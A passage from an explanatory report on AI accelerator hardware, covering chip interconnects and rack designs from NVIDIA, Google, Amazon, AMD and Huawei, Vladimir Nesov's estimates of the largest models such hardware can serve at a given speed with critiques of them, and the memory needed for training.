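For a single user, the fixed delay matters far more than the links' bandwidth. In the previous section's example, 100 Rubin GPUs sharing a dense 70-gigabyte model could read all its weights in under 40 microseconds. If the model has 80 layers, as Llama 3 70B does, each token needs 160 exchanges. Each exchange moves only 16 kilobytes, which takes about a hundredth of a microsecond. With an assumed fixed delay of 2 microseconds, the exchanges take 320 microseconds, almost nine times as long as reading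 the weights. Halving the delay would make output about 1.8 times as fast, while doubling the bandwidth would make almost no difference.

NVIDIA's links have more bandwidth than most, but not the shortest delay. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that NVLink's delay in the Blackwell generation is several times that of the links between Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The Rubin generation reduces the delay by using fewer back-and-forth messages per transfer. NVIDIA instead compares its links with off-the-shelf Ethernet, and lists a delay a third as long.

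### Switches, grids and racks

NVIDIA's standard servers link eight GPUs, and since 2024 the company has also sold racks that link 72. In both, the GPUs connect to switch chips instead of directly to one another. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that a Rubin GPU has 36 links and its rack has 36 switch chips, so each GPU can have a link to every switch. A message between any two GPUs passes through one switch, and every pair of GPUs has the same bandwidth and delay. Traffic that leaves the rack goes through two network cards per GPU, which together carry 0.2 TB/s in each direction, a ninth of what the GPU's links inside the rack, called NVLink, carry.

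Google has long connected each TPU directly to its neighbours in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join up. A torus can link thousands of chips without switches, but data for a distant chip has to pass through others. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, work out the worst case for 1,024 chips in a grid of 8 by 8 by 16. A message travels at most halfway round each ring, so the longest route is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Long routes cause little trouble in dense training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, but they slow down expert parallelism.

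Google therefore designed two systems for its 2026 generation. The TPU 8t, for pretraining, keeps the torus and links 9,600 chips. The TPU 8i, for running models and for reinforcement learning, uses a layout called Boardfly. Each board holds four chips, eight boards form a group, and 36 groups make a pod of 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. Direct links join every board in a group to the others, and optical switches join every group to the others. The longest route in a pod is seven hops, which Gupta and Mugazambi say cuts delay by up to 50 per cent for communication-heavy work. In November 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more systems.

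Amazon's Trainium2 systems also used a torus, but the largest Trainium3 system, which Amazon launched in December 2025, links 144 chips through switches. AMD's Helios rack has 72 GPUs, like NVIDIA's, and sends its scale-up traffic over Ethernet hardware. It has 50% more memory than a Rubin rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks, using optical links between the racks. Each chip is much slower than NVIDIA's, so Huawei links more of them. It has also announced a successor, the Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips.

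The link bandwidths in the table combine both directions. The TPU figures are converted from the 19.2 terabits per second listed in xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8*. Most of the HBM totals are the number of chips times the memory per chip. For a TPU 8t pod, this gives 2 petabytes, the same total that StorageReview reports. The Trainium, Helios and Huawei rows use the makers' announced specifications.

| System | Chips | Total HBM | Link bandwidth per chip | In use from |
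|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 server | 8 | 0.64 TB | 0.9 TB/s | 2022 |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 13.4 TB | 1.8 TB/s | First racks 2024, volume 2025 |
| NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 20.7 TB | 1.8 TB/s | 2025 |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 20.7 TB | 3.6 TB/s | Planned for second half of 2026 |
| Google TPU 8i pod | 1,152 | 332 TB | 2.4 TB/s | Announced April 2026 |
| Google TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | 2,070 TB | 2.4 TB/s | Announced April 2026 |
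| Amazon Trainium3 UltraServer | 144 | 20.7 TB | About 2.5 TB/s | December 2025 |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 31 TB | 3.6 TB/s | Planned for second half of 2026 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 49 TB | About 0.8 TB/s | 2025 |

Bandwidth per chip isn't directly comparable between a torus and a switched rack, because each chip in a torus uses part of its bandwidth to pass on other chips' data. Comparing the number of chips can also be misleading. A TPU 8t pod has a hundred times the memory of a Rubin rack, but an operator would normally divide the pod among many copies of a model or use it to train a single model.

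### What NVIDIA's rack labels count

NVIDIA's labels often cause errors because the company changed what the number in them refers to, then changed it back. The "72" in GB200 NVL72 is the number of GPU packages, the units that plug into the board. In the Blackwell and Rubin generations, each package contains two large dies that work as one GPU.

HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* reported that in March 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that rack names would count dies instead of packages from the next generation on. The Rubin rack, which has 72 packages with two dies each, became "NVL144". Its planned successor, Rubin Ultra, became "NVL576", for 144 packages with four dies each, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack*. NVIDIA went back to counting packages in December 2025, and the Rubin rack is now called NVL72 again.

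The company then reused both of the larger numbers for different machines:

| Label | In 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | 72 packages in one rack (Blackwell) | 72 packages in one rack (Blackwell, Rubin, Rubin Ultra) |
| NVL144 | 72 Rubin packages in one rack | 144 Rubin Ultra packages in one rack |
| NVL576 | 144 Rubin Ultra packages in one rack | 576 Rubin Ultra packages in eight racks |

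In a forecast from 2025, "NVL576" therefore means a machine with a quarter as many packages as the one that now carries the label. NVIDIA's own pages mix the two naming systems. A 2025 NVIDIA blog post has a note at the top about the change from NVL144 to NVL72, but the text below still describes a rack that connects "576 Rubin Ultra GPUs".

### One group of 256 or eight groups of 32

*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* simulates DeepSeek R1 on 256 B200 GPUs to test whether one large group of chips works better than several small ones. Either all 256 GPUs share a single copy of the experts, or eight groups of 32 each have their own copy. The small groups always have 900 GB/s links, while the large group has links of 900, 300 or 100 GB/s, because it is hard to keep links fast across so many chips.

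With texts of 2,048 tokens and batches large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, the eight small groups produced as much output as the large group did with 900 GB/s links. In the large group, each GPU holds only one expert per layer, but that expert receives tokens from eight times as many users. Arithmetic then limits the GPU's speed, so spreading out the experts does not increase output.

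With texts of 16,384 tokens, the single group of 256 GPUs did better than the eight smaller groups, even with its links cut to 300 GB/s, because it had more memory free for KV caches. DeepSeek R1's weights take 1.34 terabytes at 16 bits, so storing one copy instead of eight frees about 9 terabytes across the 256 GPUs. Each text needs roughly 1.15 gigabytes of cache, so this makes room for around 8,000 more users. The larger batch produces more output each time the GPUs read the weights.

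The large group also has a weakness that faster links cannot fix. Some experts are used more than others, and a GPU that holds only one heavily used expert slows down all the rest. In a group of 32, each GPU holds eight experts, so busy and idle ones partly balance out. When the simulation made the use of experts very uneven, the imbalance between GPUs was about six times as large in the group of 256 as in the groups of 32, and the eight small groups produced more output than the large one.

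These results come from a simulator, which the researchers checked against an eight-GPU H100 server and against published timings for traffic between servers. They concern one model, DeepSeek R1, which is small by 2026 standards. Eight copies of it take up about a fifth of the memory in 256 B200s. Eight copies of a model several times larger would leave much less room for caches, so the large group should have an advantage at shorter texts as well.

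### Waiting for the slowest chip

Li, Peng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) measured how much time GPUs in a GB200 NVL72 rack spend on coordination. They ran DeepSeek R1's prefill on groups of four GPUs, with prompts of roughly 6,400 to 8,000 tokens, which vary less in length than real traffic. Sending data took 9.6 per cent of the time for each step, and waiting for the slowest GPU took another 12.3 per cent. Even with some of the fastest links available, the GPUs lost more time to uneven work than to moving data.

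To solve this, the team moves the experts instead of the tokens. Each GPU permanently stores a share of every layer's experts. While it works on one layer, it copies the missing experts for the next layer from the other GPUs, then deletes them after use. No GPU has to wait for the others to finish a layer. This works only when the links are fast enough and the prompts long enough for the copying to finish before the next layer starts, so the team used it for prefill and not for decode.

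Removing the waiting and the exchanges should have saved about 22 per cent of each step, but the first version saved only 12 per cent. Copying data while calculating used extra power, so the GPUs lowered their clock speed to stay within their limits. GPUs also tended to request experts from the same neighbour at the same time. Under a simple probability model, a request in a group of four GPUs collides with another in this way more than half the time. Li, Peng and colleagues reduced the resulting queues by splitting each transfer into small slices and serving the requests in turn. In a complete system, the method gave 8.8 per cent more output per GPU at speeds of 20 to 100 tokens per second per user.

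### How much faster the new racks are

NVIDIA advertises that a GB200 NVL72 rack runs models with trillions of parameters 30 times as fast as its predecessor. According to the footnote, the comparison is with eight-GPU H100 servers connected by InfiniBand, using prompts of 32,768 tokens, answers of 1,024 tokens and a limit of 50 milliseconds per token. The footnote also calls the performance "projected", so the 30x figure is not a measurement.

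That comparison changes several things at once. The GB200 has 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth and can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot. If the H100s used 8-bit weights, these two changes alone would make reading the weights almost five times as fast. The rest of the 30x must come from the other differences, including faster arithmetic and the move from eight linked GPUs to 72. The ratio also depends on the speed chosen for the comparison, and it becomes very large near the highest speed the older system can reach.

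NVIDIA claims that NVLink gives up to 2.3 times the decode output of leading Ethernet equipment, which is a better guide to the effect of the links alone. This figure still comes from the seller, and one of the three models behind it was simulated, with 2 trillion parameters.

To compare Rubin with Blackwell, Ibarra and colleagues used results from the cloud company CoreWeave and their own benchmarks of Blackwell racks. Both generations link 72 GPUs, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of group size. CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1 on a pre-production Rubin rack, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. SemiAnalysis had not verified CoreWeave's figures. The table shows approximate output per megawatt relative to a GB300 rack running July 2026 software.

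| Speed for each user | Rubin's output per megawatt, relative to GB300 |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per second | 2x |
| 200 tokens per second | 4x |
| 300 tokens per second | 5.4x |
| 350 tokens per second | GB300 cannot reach this speed |

Rubin's 5.4x advantage over the GB300 at 300 tokens per second reflects the GB300's limits more than Rubin's strength, because the older rack can barely run at that speed. The article's introduction gives the same number as a comparison with the GB200, but its detailed results show that the GB200 can't reach 300 tokens per second. CoreWeave's headline figure of 10x, at about 150 tokens per second, compares Rubin with a GB200 running software from 2025.

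The gains in cost are smaller, because a Rubin GPU costs more to run. Ibarra and colleagues estimate $3.57 per hour for a Rubin GPU, including its share of the building and electricity, against $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200. Output from Rubin costs about two-thirds as much as output from a GB200 at up to 100 tokens per second, and a third as much at 200. The new rack is therefore a moderate improvement at ordinary chatbot speeds and a much larger one for people who pay for fast answers. The test used DeepSeek R1, which doesn't need the extra memory, so it may understate Rubin's advantage with the largest models.

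### How far copper reaches

Most scale-up links inside a rack use copper wire, which is cheap and reliable but can carry fast signals only a short distance. Chu and colleagues describe several causes of this limit. At high frequencies, current crowds into the surface of the metal, where any roughness adds resistance. The insulation around the wire turns part of the signal into heat. Joints and changes of layer in a circuit board reflect some of the signal, and neighbouring wires interfere with one another. These losses grow with the data rate, so each increase in speed shortens the distance copper can cover.

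Circuit boards lose more of the signal than cables do. In Blackwell racks, a signal of 200 gigabits per second had to cross half of each tray, which was too far for a board, so NVIDIA used cables that were easy to damage during assembly. For Rubin, it moved the network chips to the front of the tray, next to the sockets. A slower signal of 64 gigabits per second now covers the long stretch, about half a metre of board, though even this required smoother copper and better insulation.

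NVIDIA still uses copper cables between trays. It counts 5,000 of them in the back of a Rubin rack, with a total length of more than two miles. Copper's short reach is a major reason the company packs 72 GPUs into one cabinet, which then needs liquid cooling.

### Circuit boards in place of cables

Kyber, NVIDIA's 144-GPU rack design, replaces most of these cables with midplanes, large circuit boards that stand upright in the middle of the rack. Trays of GPUs plug into one side and trays of switches into the other. SemiAnalysis describes a design with two midplanes, each serving 18 trays of four GPUs. Some copper cables remain because the distance from the midplane to the switch chips is too long for a circuit board.

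A midplane is hard to make. Its impedance, or electrical resistance to fast signals, has to stay within 5 per cent of the target, according to Tom's Hardware. Glenn Lockwood, a storage and supercomputing specialist, counted the connectors on a 2025 prototype and found that each side of a midplane had more than 10,000 pins. He worried that inserting the trays would bend them. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that manufacturing problems had delayed Kyber to 2028, which NVIDIA denied (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*).

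The number of ports on each switch chip also limits how many GPUs can be linked. According to SemiAnalysis, each switch has 144 ports and each Rubin Ultra GPU has 72 links. With 72 switches, every GPU can have one link to every switch, which uses all the ports at 144 GPUs. Linking more GPUs means using switches with more ports, accepting less bandwidth between some GPUs, or adding a second layer of switches, which increases delay.

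### Light between racks

Optical fibre carries fast signals much further than copper, but a device at each end has to convert them between electricity and light. In most data centres these devices are modules that plug into the edge of a switch. They use a lot of power, and a large scale-up group needs thousands of them. SemiAnalysis worked out a design for 576 GB200 GPUs that used these modules and found that the modules made the system too expensive to be worthwhile.

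Co-packaged optics moves the conversion between electrical and optical signals into the same package as the switch chip, so the electrical signal travels only a few millimetres or centimetres. This saves power, but the parts are harder to manufacture, and a faulty one is harder to replace than a plug-in module. NVIDIA plans to use the technique for the eight-rack NVL576. Copper would connect the GPUs within each rack, and optical links would connect the racks through a second layer of switches. NVIDIA has built a working prototype called Polyphe from GB200 racks. According to SemiAnalysis, it uses plug-in modules.

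SemiAnalysis expects NVIDIA to make the Rubin Ultra version only in small numbers for testing, and to begin volume production with the next generation, Feynman, in which eight Kyber racks would form a group of 1,152 GPUs. Google's TPU 8i pod has the same number of chips and already uses optical links between its groups.

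## How large a model the hardware can run

A model that is too large for its hardware still runs, but slowly. The serving limit is the largest model, measured in total parameters, that given hardware can run at a stated output speed. In 2026, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, estimated this limit for successive generations of NVIDIA hardware and compared it with the size of model that developers would want to train each year up to 2031.

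### Nesov's calculation

Nesov targets 80 tokens per second for each user and assumes that speculative decoding yields an average of three tokens per pass through the model. Each pass can then take at most 3 ÷ 80 seconds, or 37.5 milliseconds. As a rule of thumb, the weights, at 4 bits each, take up half of the memory, and KV caches fill the other half. If the weights took up much more, the remaining memory would hold KV caches for too few users to justify the time spent reading the weights.

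A model too large for one scale-up system can run on several in a pipeline. Suppose there are *N* systems, and each takes time *T* to read its entire memory. Reading the weights takes *T* ÷ 2 at each system, and a user's request has to wait for this at all *N* of them.

The KV caches take less time. Users move through the pipeline in *N* groups, each at a different system, so a system reads only the caches of the group it is working on. That is one *N*th of the caches it holds, which adds up to *T* ÷ 2 over the whole pipeline. The condition is therefore:

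(*N* + 1) × *T* ÷ 2 ≤ 37.5 milliseconds

A GB200 rack can read its entire memory in 24 milliseconds. A pass takes 36 milliseconds with two racks, which is just short enough, and 48 milliseconds with three, which is too long. At 4 bits per parameter, each byte holds two parameters. The weights fill half of the memory, so the model can have one parameter per byte of total memory. Two racks with nearly 14 terabytes each can therefore hold a model of about 27 trillion parameters.

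For Rubin, Nesov used the original bandwidth of 22 TB/s, which gives a read time of 13 milliseconds. Four racks take 32.5 milliseconds and five would take 39, so the limit is four racks, or about 83 trillion parameters. At the reduced bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s, four racks take exactly 37.5 milliseconds, so the limit stays the same but with no time to spare.

The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 but the same bandwidth, so reading all of its memory takes 36 milliseconds. Two racks would take 54 milliseconds, which is too long, so the model has to fit on one rack, which limits it to about 20 trillion parameters. By this calculation, the largest model that GB300 racks can run is smaller than the largest that GB200 racks can run.

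### Bandwidth matters more than capacity

A rearrangement of the formula, which is not Nesov's own, explains that odd result. The read time *T* is a system's capacity *C* divided by its total bandwidth *B*. Substituting this, and allowing fractions of a system, gives:

serving limit ≈ 0.075 seconds × *B* − *C*

With bandwidth in terabytes per second and capacity in terabytes, the answer is in trillions of parameters.

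The systems in a pipeline work on a given request one after another, so adding racks provides more room for weights but no more time to read them. With a total bandwidth of 576 TB/s, a GB200 rack can read 21.6 terabytes in 37.5 milliseconds. Almost 7 terabytes of that is KV cache. The remaining 15 terabytes can hold about 30 trillion 4-bit parameters. For a GB300 rack, the same formula gives 23 trillion, because its larger memory holds more cache to read. Nesov's figures of 27 and 20 trillion are lower because they are rounded down to whole racks. Rounding matters more for the older H200 server, whose limit falls from about 1.7 trillion parameters to 1.1 trillion.

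For the GB200, 10 per cent more bandwidth raises the limit by about 15 per cent, while 10 per cent more capacity lowers it by about 5 per cent. The drop comes from the assumption that caches always fill half of the memory. An operator could leave a third of each GB300's memory empty and run the same model as on a GB200, so extra capacity does no harm, but it doesn't allow a larger model at the same speed.

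However, memory capacity has a large effect on cost. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared the two racks running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. The highest speeds per user were almost equal, at 74 tokens per second on the GB200 and 73 on the GB300. But at 27 tokens per second per user, the GB300 handled 2.83 times as many tokens per GPU, at less than half the cost per token. SemiAnalysis attributes this mainly to the extra memory, which let the prefill GPUs run larger batches and keep the decode GPUs busy.

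The test didn't use speculative decoding, so 27 tokens per second corresponds to Nesov's target of 80, which includes a threefold gain from that technique. At that speed, memory capacity mattered most for the cost of running a model far below the serving limit. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* also found that extra memory helps in long agent sessions, because more of each session's KV cache can stay in HBM.

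### Why the figures are upper bounds

Nesov gets 80 tokens per second by counting only the time spent reading memory, and expects communication and calculation to lower the real speed to perhaps 60. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) uses a similar method for a DeepSeek model on 16 GPUs, but adds the time taken to send data over the network.

SemiAnalysis' measurements suggest that the loss can be much greater than Nesov expects. When the GB200 served DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a single user, each token took 13 milliseconds. The eight GPUs used for decode could read the model's active weights, about 25 gigabytes at 4 bits, in 0.4 milliseconds. Communication, software overheads and other work took up nearly all of the 13 milliseconds.

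Large batches use the hardware better, but they were slow. With 3,072 requests in progress, each decode step on the GB300 took 39 milliseconds, slightly more than the total time Nesov allows, for a model with less than a tenth of the parameters in Nesov's limit. Better software may shorten this, but for now 20 trillion parameters is a limit based on memory alone, which assumes that everything else takes no time.

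### Which constraint binds in each year

Whether the serving limit matters depends on how large a model developers want. Nesov estimates that size from pretraining compute, assuming that the largest training runs last three months and use 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed.

More compute can go into a larger model or into more training data. For a dense model, Nesov puts the best balance at about 40 tokens per parameter, based on Meta's report on Llama 3. For mixture-of-experts models, a 2025 study suggests three times that ratio at 8x sparsity and six times at 30x, which gives 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter. Nesov assumes 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP for 2026. At 8x sparsity and 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that would suit a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters and about 10 trillion in total, trained on 160 trillion tokens.

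Nesov expects developers to run short of data from 2027 on, assuming there are 200 trillion tokens of unique text and other material. The 2028 model would ideally have 3.7 trillion active parameters and train on 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the assumed supply. Nesov splits the shortfall evenly between repeating data and enlarging the model, so developers go through the data 2.1 times and make the model 2.1 times as large. The model would then have 7.9 trillion active parameters, or 240 trillion in total at 30x sparsity.

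The table lists Nesov's estimates, with parameters in trillions. It places each system about a year after its release, when Nesov expects enough units to be running. The later rows are based on NVIDIA's original plans, which are now in doubt because Kyber has reportedly been delayed.

| Year | Hardware in the pipeline | Serving limit | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Active parameters wanted | Total parameters wanted | What limits size |
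|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 H100 servers | 1.3 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 0.17 | 1.3 | Both about equally |
| 2024 | 1 H200 server | 1.1 | 2×10²⁶ | 0.53 | 4.2 | Serving limit |
| 2025 | 2 GB200 racks | 27 | 6×10²⁶ | 0.9 | 7.2 | Compute |
| 2026 | 1 GB300 rack | 20 | 1.3×10²⁷ | 1.3 | 10 | Compute, at 8x sparsity |
| 2027 | 4 Rubin racks | 83 | 6×10²⁷ | 3.8 | 30 | Compute at 8x, serving limit at 30x |
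| 2028 | 4 Rubin Ultra Kyber racks | 442 | 2×10²⁸ | 7.9 | 240 | Compute |
| 2029 | 3 eight-rack Feynman systems | 1,700 | 8×10²⁸ | 22 | 650 | Compute |
| 2030 | 4 improved Feynman systems | 2,900 | 1×10²⁹ | 26 | 790 | Compute |
| 2031 | As in 2030 | At least 2,900 | 2.2×10²⁹ | 48 | 1,400 | Compute |

The constraint was tightest in 2024. Pretraining compute had grown about tenfold in a year, but NVIDIA's standard servers still linked only eight GPUs. Developers would have wanted a model nearly four times the serving limit, so they had to build a smaller one or accept slow and expensive output.

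Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* offers another explanation for the small models of that period. After ChatGPT became popular, running models took up a large share of developers' spending. Developers then had reason to train smaller models with a higher ratio of data to model size than usual, because each later use would be cheaper. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different forecasts. If the cost of heavy use was the main reason, larger racks alone would not lead developers to build much larger models.

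The 2025 jump in the serving limit also came later in practice than in the table, because few GB200 racks were running for most of that year. Nesov guesses that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, had about 7 trillion parameters. On the eight-GPU B200 servers of the time, such a model would have needed a pipeline of five servers, and each pass would have taken 68 milliseconds. Even with speculative decoding, that would have limited output to 44 tokens per second. Companies with other chips had an advantage. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* suggests that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had several trillion parameters and ran on Google and Amazon systems with 6 to 8 terabytes of memory each.

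In a later update, Nesov put the largest practical models at roughly 2 trillion total parameters in 2025, 20 trillion in 2026, 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. Nesov also guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Astra 6 have 10 to 20 trillion, but neither company has published a figure, so these guesses cannot confirm the calculation. The update cites Elon Musk's statement that xAI was training models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters, which is some evidence that one developer was aiming for roughly the size in the 2026 estimate.

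Of the 24-fold increase from 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028, only a factor of about three comes from using more compute at the best balance of parameters and data. Higher sparsity accounts for a factor of almost four, and the shortage of data for a factor of two.

Nesov argues that developers will probably build models at least about this large. Most of the cost of running a model depends on its active parameters and KV cache, so increasing total parameters adds little to the cost until they start to slow the system down. This is a reasonable account of the incentive, but SemiAnalysis' comparison weakens it. A larger model leaves less memory for caches, and the comparison showed that a shortage of memory can be expensive well before a model reaches the serving limit.

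### The DeepSeek-V3 objection

The formula assumes that a layer's experts all sit within one scale-up system. But DeepSeek spreads each layer's experts in DeepSeek-V3, which has the same size and design as DeepSeek R1, across several eight-GPU servers connected by InfiniBand. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an arrangement in which the smallest group for decode has 320 GPUs in 40 servers, with 25.6 terabytes of memory in total.

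If 320 GPUs can read a layer's weights together, the serving limit should be based on the combined bandwidth of all 320, not just eight. With the H100's bandwidth, the rearranged formula would then give a limit of about 55 trillion parameters, compared with Nesov's 1.3 trillion for the same generation of chips.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a later DeepSeek deployment with 144 GPUs in 18 servers, in which each GPU produced 1,850 tokens per second during decode. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that an outside team reached similar output with 96 H100s, producing 22,300 tokens per second per server, or about 2,800 per GPU.

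Those figures are totals for all users. The speed for each user was much lower. DeepSeek reported an average of 20 to 22 tokens per second per user, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025).

Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) calculated how much the network limits that speed in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. They assume that each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time and exchanges data with nine experts for each token. The traffic for one layer takes 121 microseconds at InfiniBand's 50 GB/s. The GPUs alternate between two batches to hide this delay, which doubles the time per layer to 242 microseconds. Over 61 layers, that comes to 14.8 milliseconds, or at most 67 tokens per second. The same calculation for a GB200 rack gives about 1,200 tokens per second, which they describe as purely theoretical.

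Nesov replies that spreading experts over many servers is possible but inefficient, and becomes less efficient as models grow. Every token has to cross between servers at every layer, and a model with more active parameters usually represents each token as a longer list of numbers, so there is more data to send. DeepSeek limited this traffic by restricting its router to send each token to experts on at most four servers. Nesov doubts that such restrictions would work for the largest models, but presents the serving limit as a point where cost and delay start to rise, not as a hard cap.

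The calculation by Zhao and colleagues allows a rough check of this reply. Their limit of 67 tokens per second doesn't include speculative decoding. Nesov's threefold gain from it would raise the limit to about 200, so the network alone would not prevent DeepSeek-V3 from reaching 80. Under the same assumptions, Kimi K3, which has 93 layers and uses 18 experts per token, would be limited over InfiniBand to about 22 tokens per second. Speculative decoding would raise that to 67, which is still below the target. Smaller batches would reduce the traffic but increase the cost per token.

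Nesov is therefore right that the method scales badly on the networks DeepSeek used, but newer networks weaken the argument. A Rubin GPU can send 200 GB/s outside its rack, four times the rate used in this calculation, which would raise Kimi K3's limit to about 270 tokens per second with speculative decoding. Nesov expects the lists to grow no faster than the square root of the active parameters. A model with ten times Kimi K3's active parameters would then reach about 84 tokens per second if nothing else slowed it down. That is so close to the target that a small change in the assumptions could put the model above or below it.

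### The dispute over sparsity

Nesov assumes that the largest closed models up to 2027 have 8x sparsity. Open models are much sparser, from 18x for DeepSeek R1 to 33x for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Critics on the forum asked why the leading closed models should be so much less sparse.

With the compute Nesov assumes for 2026, a model at 30x sparsity would have around 1 trillion active parameters and nearly 30 trillion in total. A GB300 rack can serve at most 20 trillion, so memory speed, not compute, would limit model size. Nesov makes the same point about 2027, when a model at the same sparsity would need 96 trillion parameters and the limit would be 83 trillion.

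Nesov replies that Chinese developers use high sparsity because they lack the compute to train or run models with many active parameters. They add inactive parameters until the model fills the memory of their systems. Adding experts improves a model with a fixed number of active parameters if memory is plentiful, while making more parameters active improves a model with a fixed total but takes more compute. A company with more compute but similar memory should therefore choose lower sparsity. Sparser models also need more data per active parameter, which is a disadvantage when data is scarce.

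One critic found this argument largely convincing, and it explains why open models are a poor guide to closed ones, but it doesn't establish that the right sparsity is 8x. OpenAI has far more compute than the Chinese companies, yet its open model gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion total parameters and about 5 billion active ones, a sparsity of over 20x. That model is small and cheap to run, so OpenAI may design its largest models differently. Forum estimates for GPT-5 also varied widely. Nesov estimated 300 to 900 billion total parameters, while another user estimated 2 trillion, with 100 billion active.

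Nesov's estimates of the models developers want also depend partly on the serving limit. The desired models move from 8x to 30x sparsity in 2028 because the hardware has room for them then. The "compute" entries in the table are therefore less independent of memory than they appear.

High sparsity could also relax the limit slightly, because a small batch doesn't use every expert. *Think Before You Grid-Search* finds that a DeepSeek model reads about 13 per cent fewer weights with a batch of 64. By the same reasoning, Kimi K3 would read about 32 per cent fewer expert weights. This reduction disappears in batches of a thousand or more, which operators need to run sparse models cheaply.

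### The speed target is a choice

Developers can serve models more slowly than the target of 80 tokens per second. DeepSeek ran a popular service at about a quarter of that speed, and GPT-4's rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters would have exceeded Nesov's limit for 2023. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* note that very fast responses matter most for interactive uses such as live voice conversation. Someone who leaves an agent working overnight might accept much slower output for a better or cheaper model.

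For other target speeds, the 0.075 in the rearranged formula becomes 6 divided by the target in tokens per second, if speculative decoding still gives a threefold gain. The table applies this without rounding to whole racks, and uses the reduced bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s for Rubin. The last column keeps the target at 80 tokens per second but assumes that speculative decoding only doubles the speed. All figures are in trillions of parameters at 4 bits, and 8-bit weights would halve them.

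| Rack | 40 tokens per second | 80 tokens per second | 160 tokens per second | 80, with a twofold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 73 | 30 | 8 | 15 |
| GB300 | 66 | 23 | 1 | 9 |
| Rubin | 187 | 83 | 31 | 48 |

Halving the target speed more than doubles the limit, because reading the KV caches takes the same time as before and all of the extra time can go to reading weights. The GB300's very low figure at 160 tokens per second results from the assumption that caches fill half of its memory. An operator who wanted that speed would serve fewer users and run a larger model, at a higher cost per token.

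The size of model a rack can run depends as much on the gain from speculative decoding as on the target speed. At the target speed, a GB300 rack might run a 23-trillion-parameter model for routine code but only a 9-trillion-parameter model for less predictable text.

Nesov defends a high target speed because reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, and reinforcement learning needs them to do so repeatedly. An attempt of 50,000 tokens takes about ten minutes at 80 tokens per second and about 42 minutes at 20, so fewer rounds of training fit into the few months a developer has at the lower speed. This is a good reason to set some minimum speed, though not 80 in particular, and it applies less once the model is trained. The same hardware could put the 2026 limit anywhere from about 10 to 70 trillion parameters, depending on the target speed and the gain from speculative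 decoding.

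## How memory and links affect training

Training a model takes much more memory than running it, because the chips have to store several numbers for every parameter. Much of the work must also happen in a fixed order, which limits how much time adding chips can save. The speed of pretraining depends mainly on arithmetic and the links between chips, while the speed of reinforcement learning depends more on how fast the model can generate text.

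### What the chips have to store

In each training step, the chips compute a gradient for every parameter, a number that indicates how changing that parameter would affect the model's errors. An optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also keeps two running averages for each parameter. The table shows a typical arrangement.

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
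|---|---|
| Weight used in calculations, at 16 bits | 2 |
| Gradient, at 16 bits | 2 |
| Precise copy of the weight, at 32 bits | 4 |
| Running average of gradients | 4 |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 |
| Total, without activations | 16 |

The precise copy is necessary because a single adjustment is often too small to change a 16-bit number. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 would need 45 terabytes, more than two Rubin racks can hold. Running it at 4 bits per parameter takes 1.4 terabytes.

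Training also needs memory for activations. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of 40 bytes per parameter for training with Adam, but the memory needed for activations depends on how much text the chips process at once, so no single figure suits every run.

DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three of the ways developers can save memory. For most parameters, the company replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that keeps one running average instead of two. It also discarded many activations and recalculated them during the backward pass, which took extra arithmetic. Finally, it divided the optimizer's data among chips that held copies of the same weights, so that each chip stored only a part.

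Memory therefore rarely determines the size of the largest clusters. *Computation-Bandwidth-Memory Trade-offs* (Fan, Weng and Li, 2025) cites a 2020 estimate that a trillion-parameter model needs about 1,024 GPUs because each has so little memory. By the count above, 56 Rubin GPUs could hold everything except the activations. Developers use tens of thousands of GPUs because fewer could not do the arithmetic in a few months.

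### One step across thousands of chips

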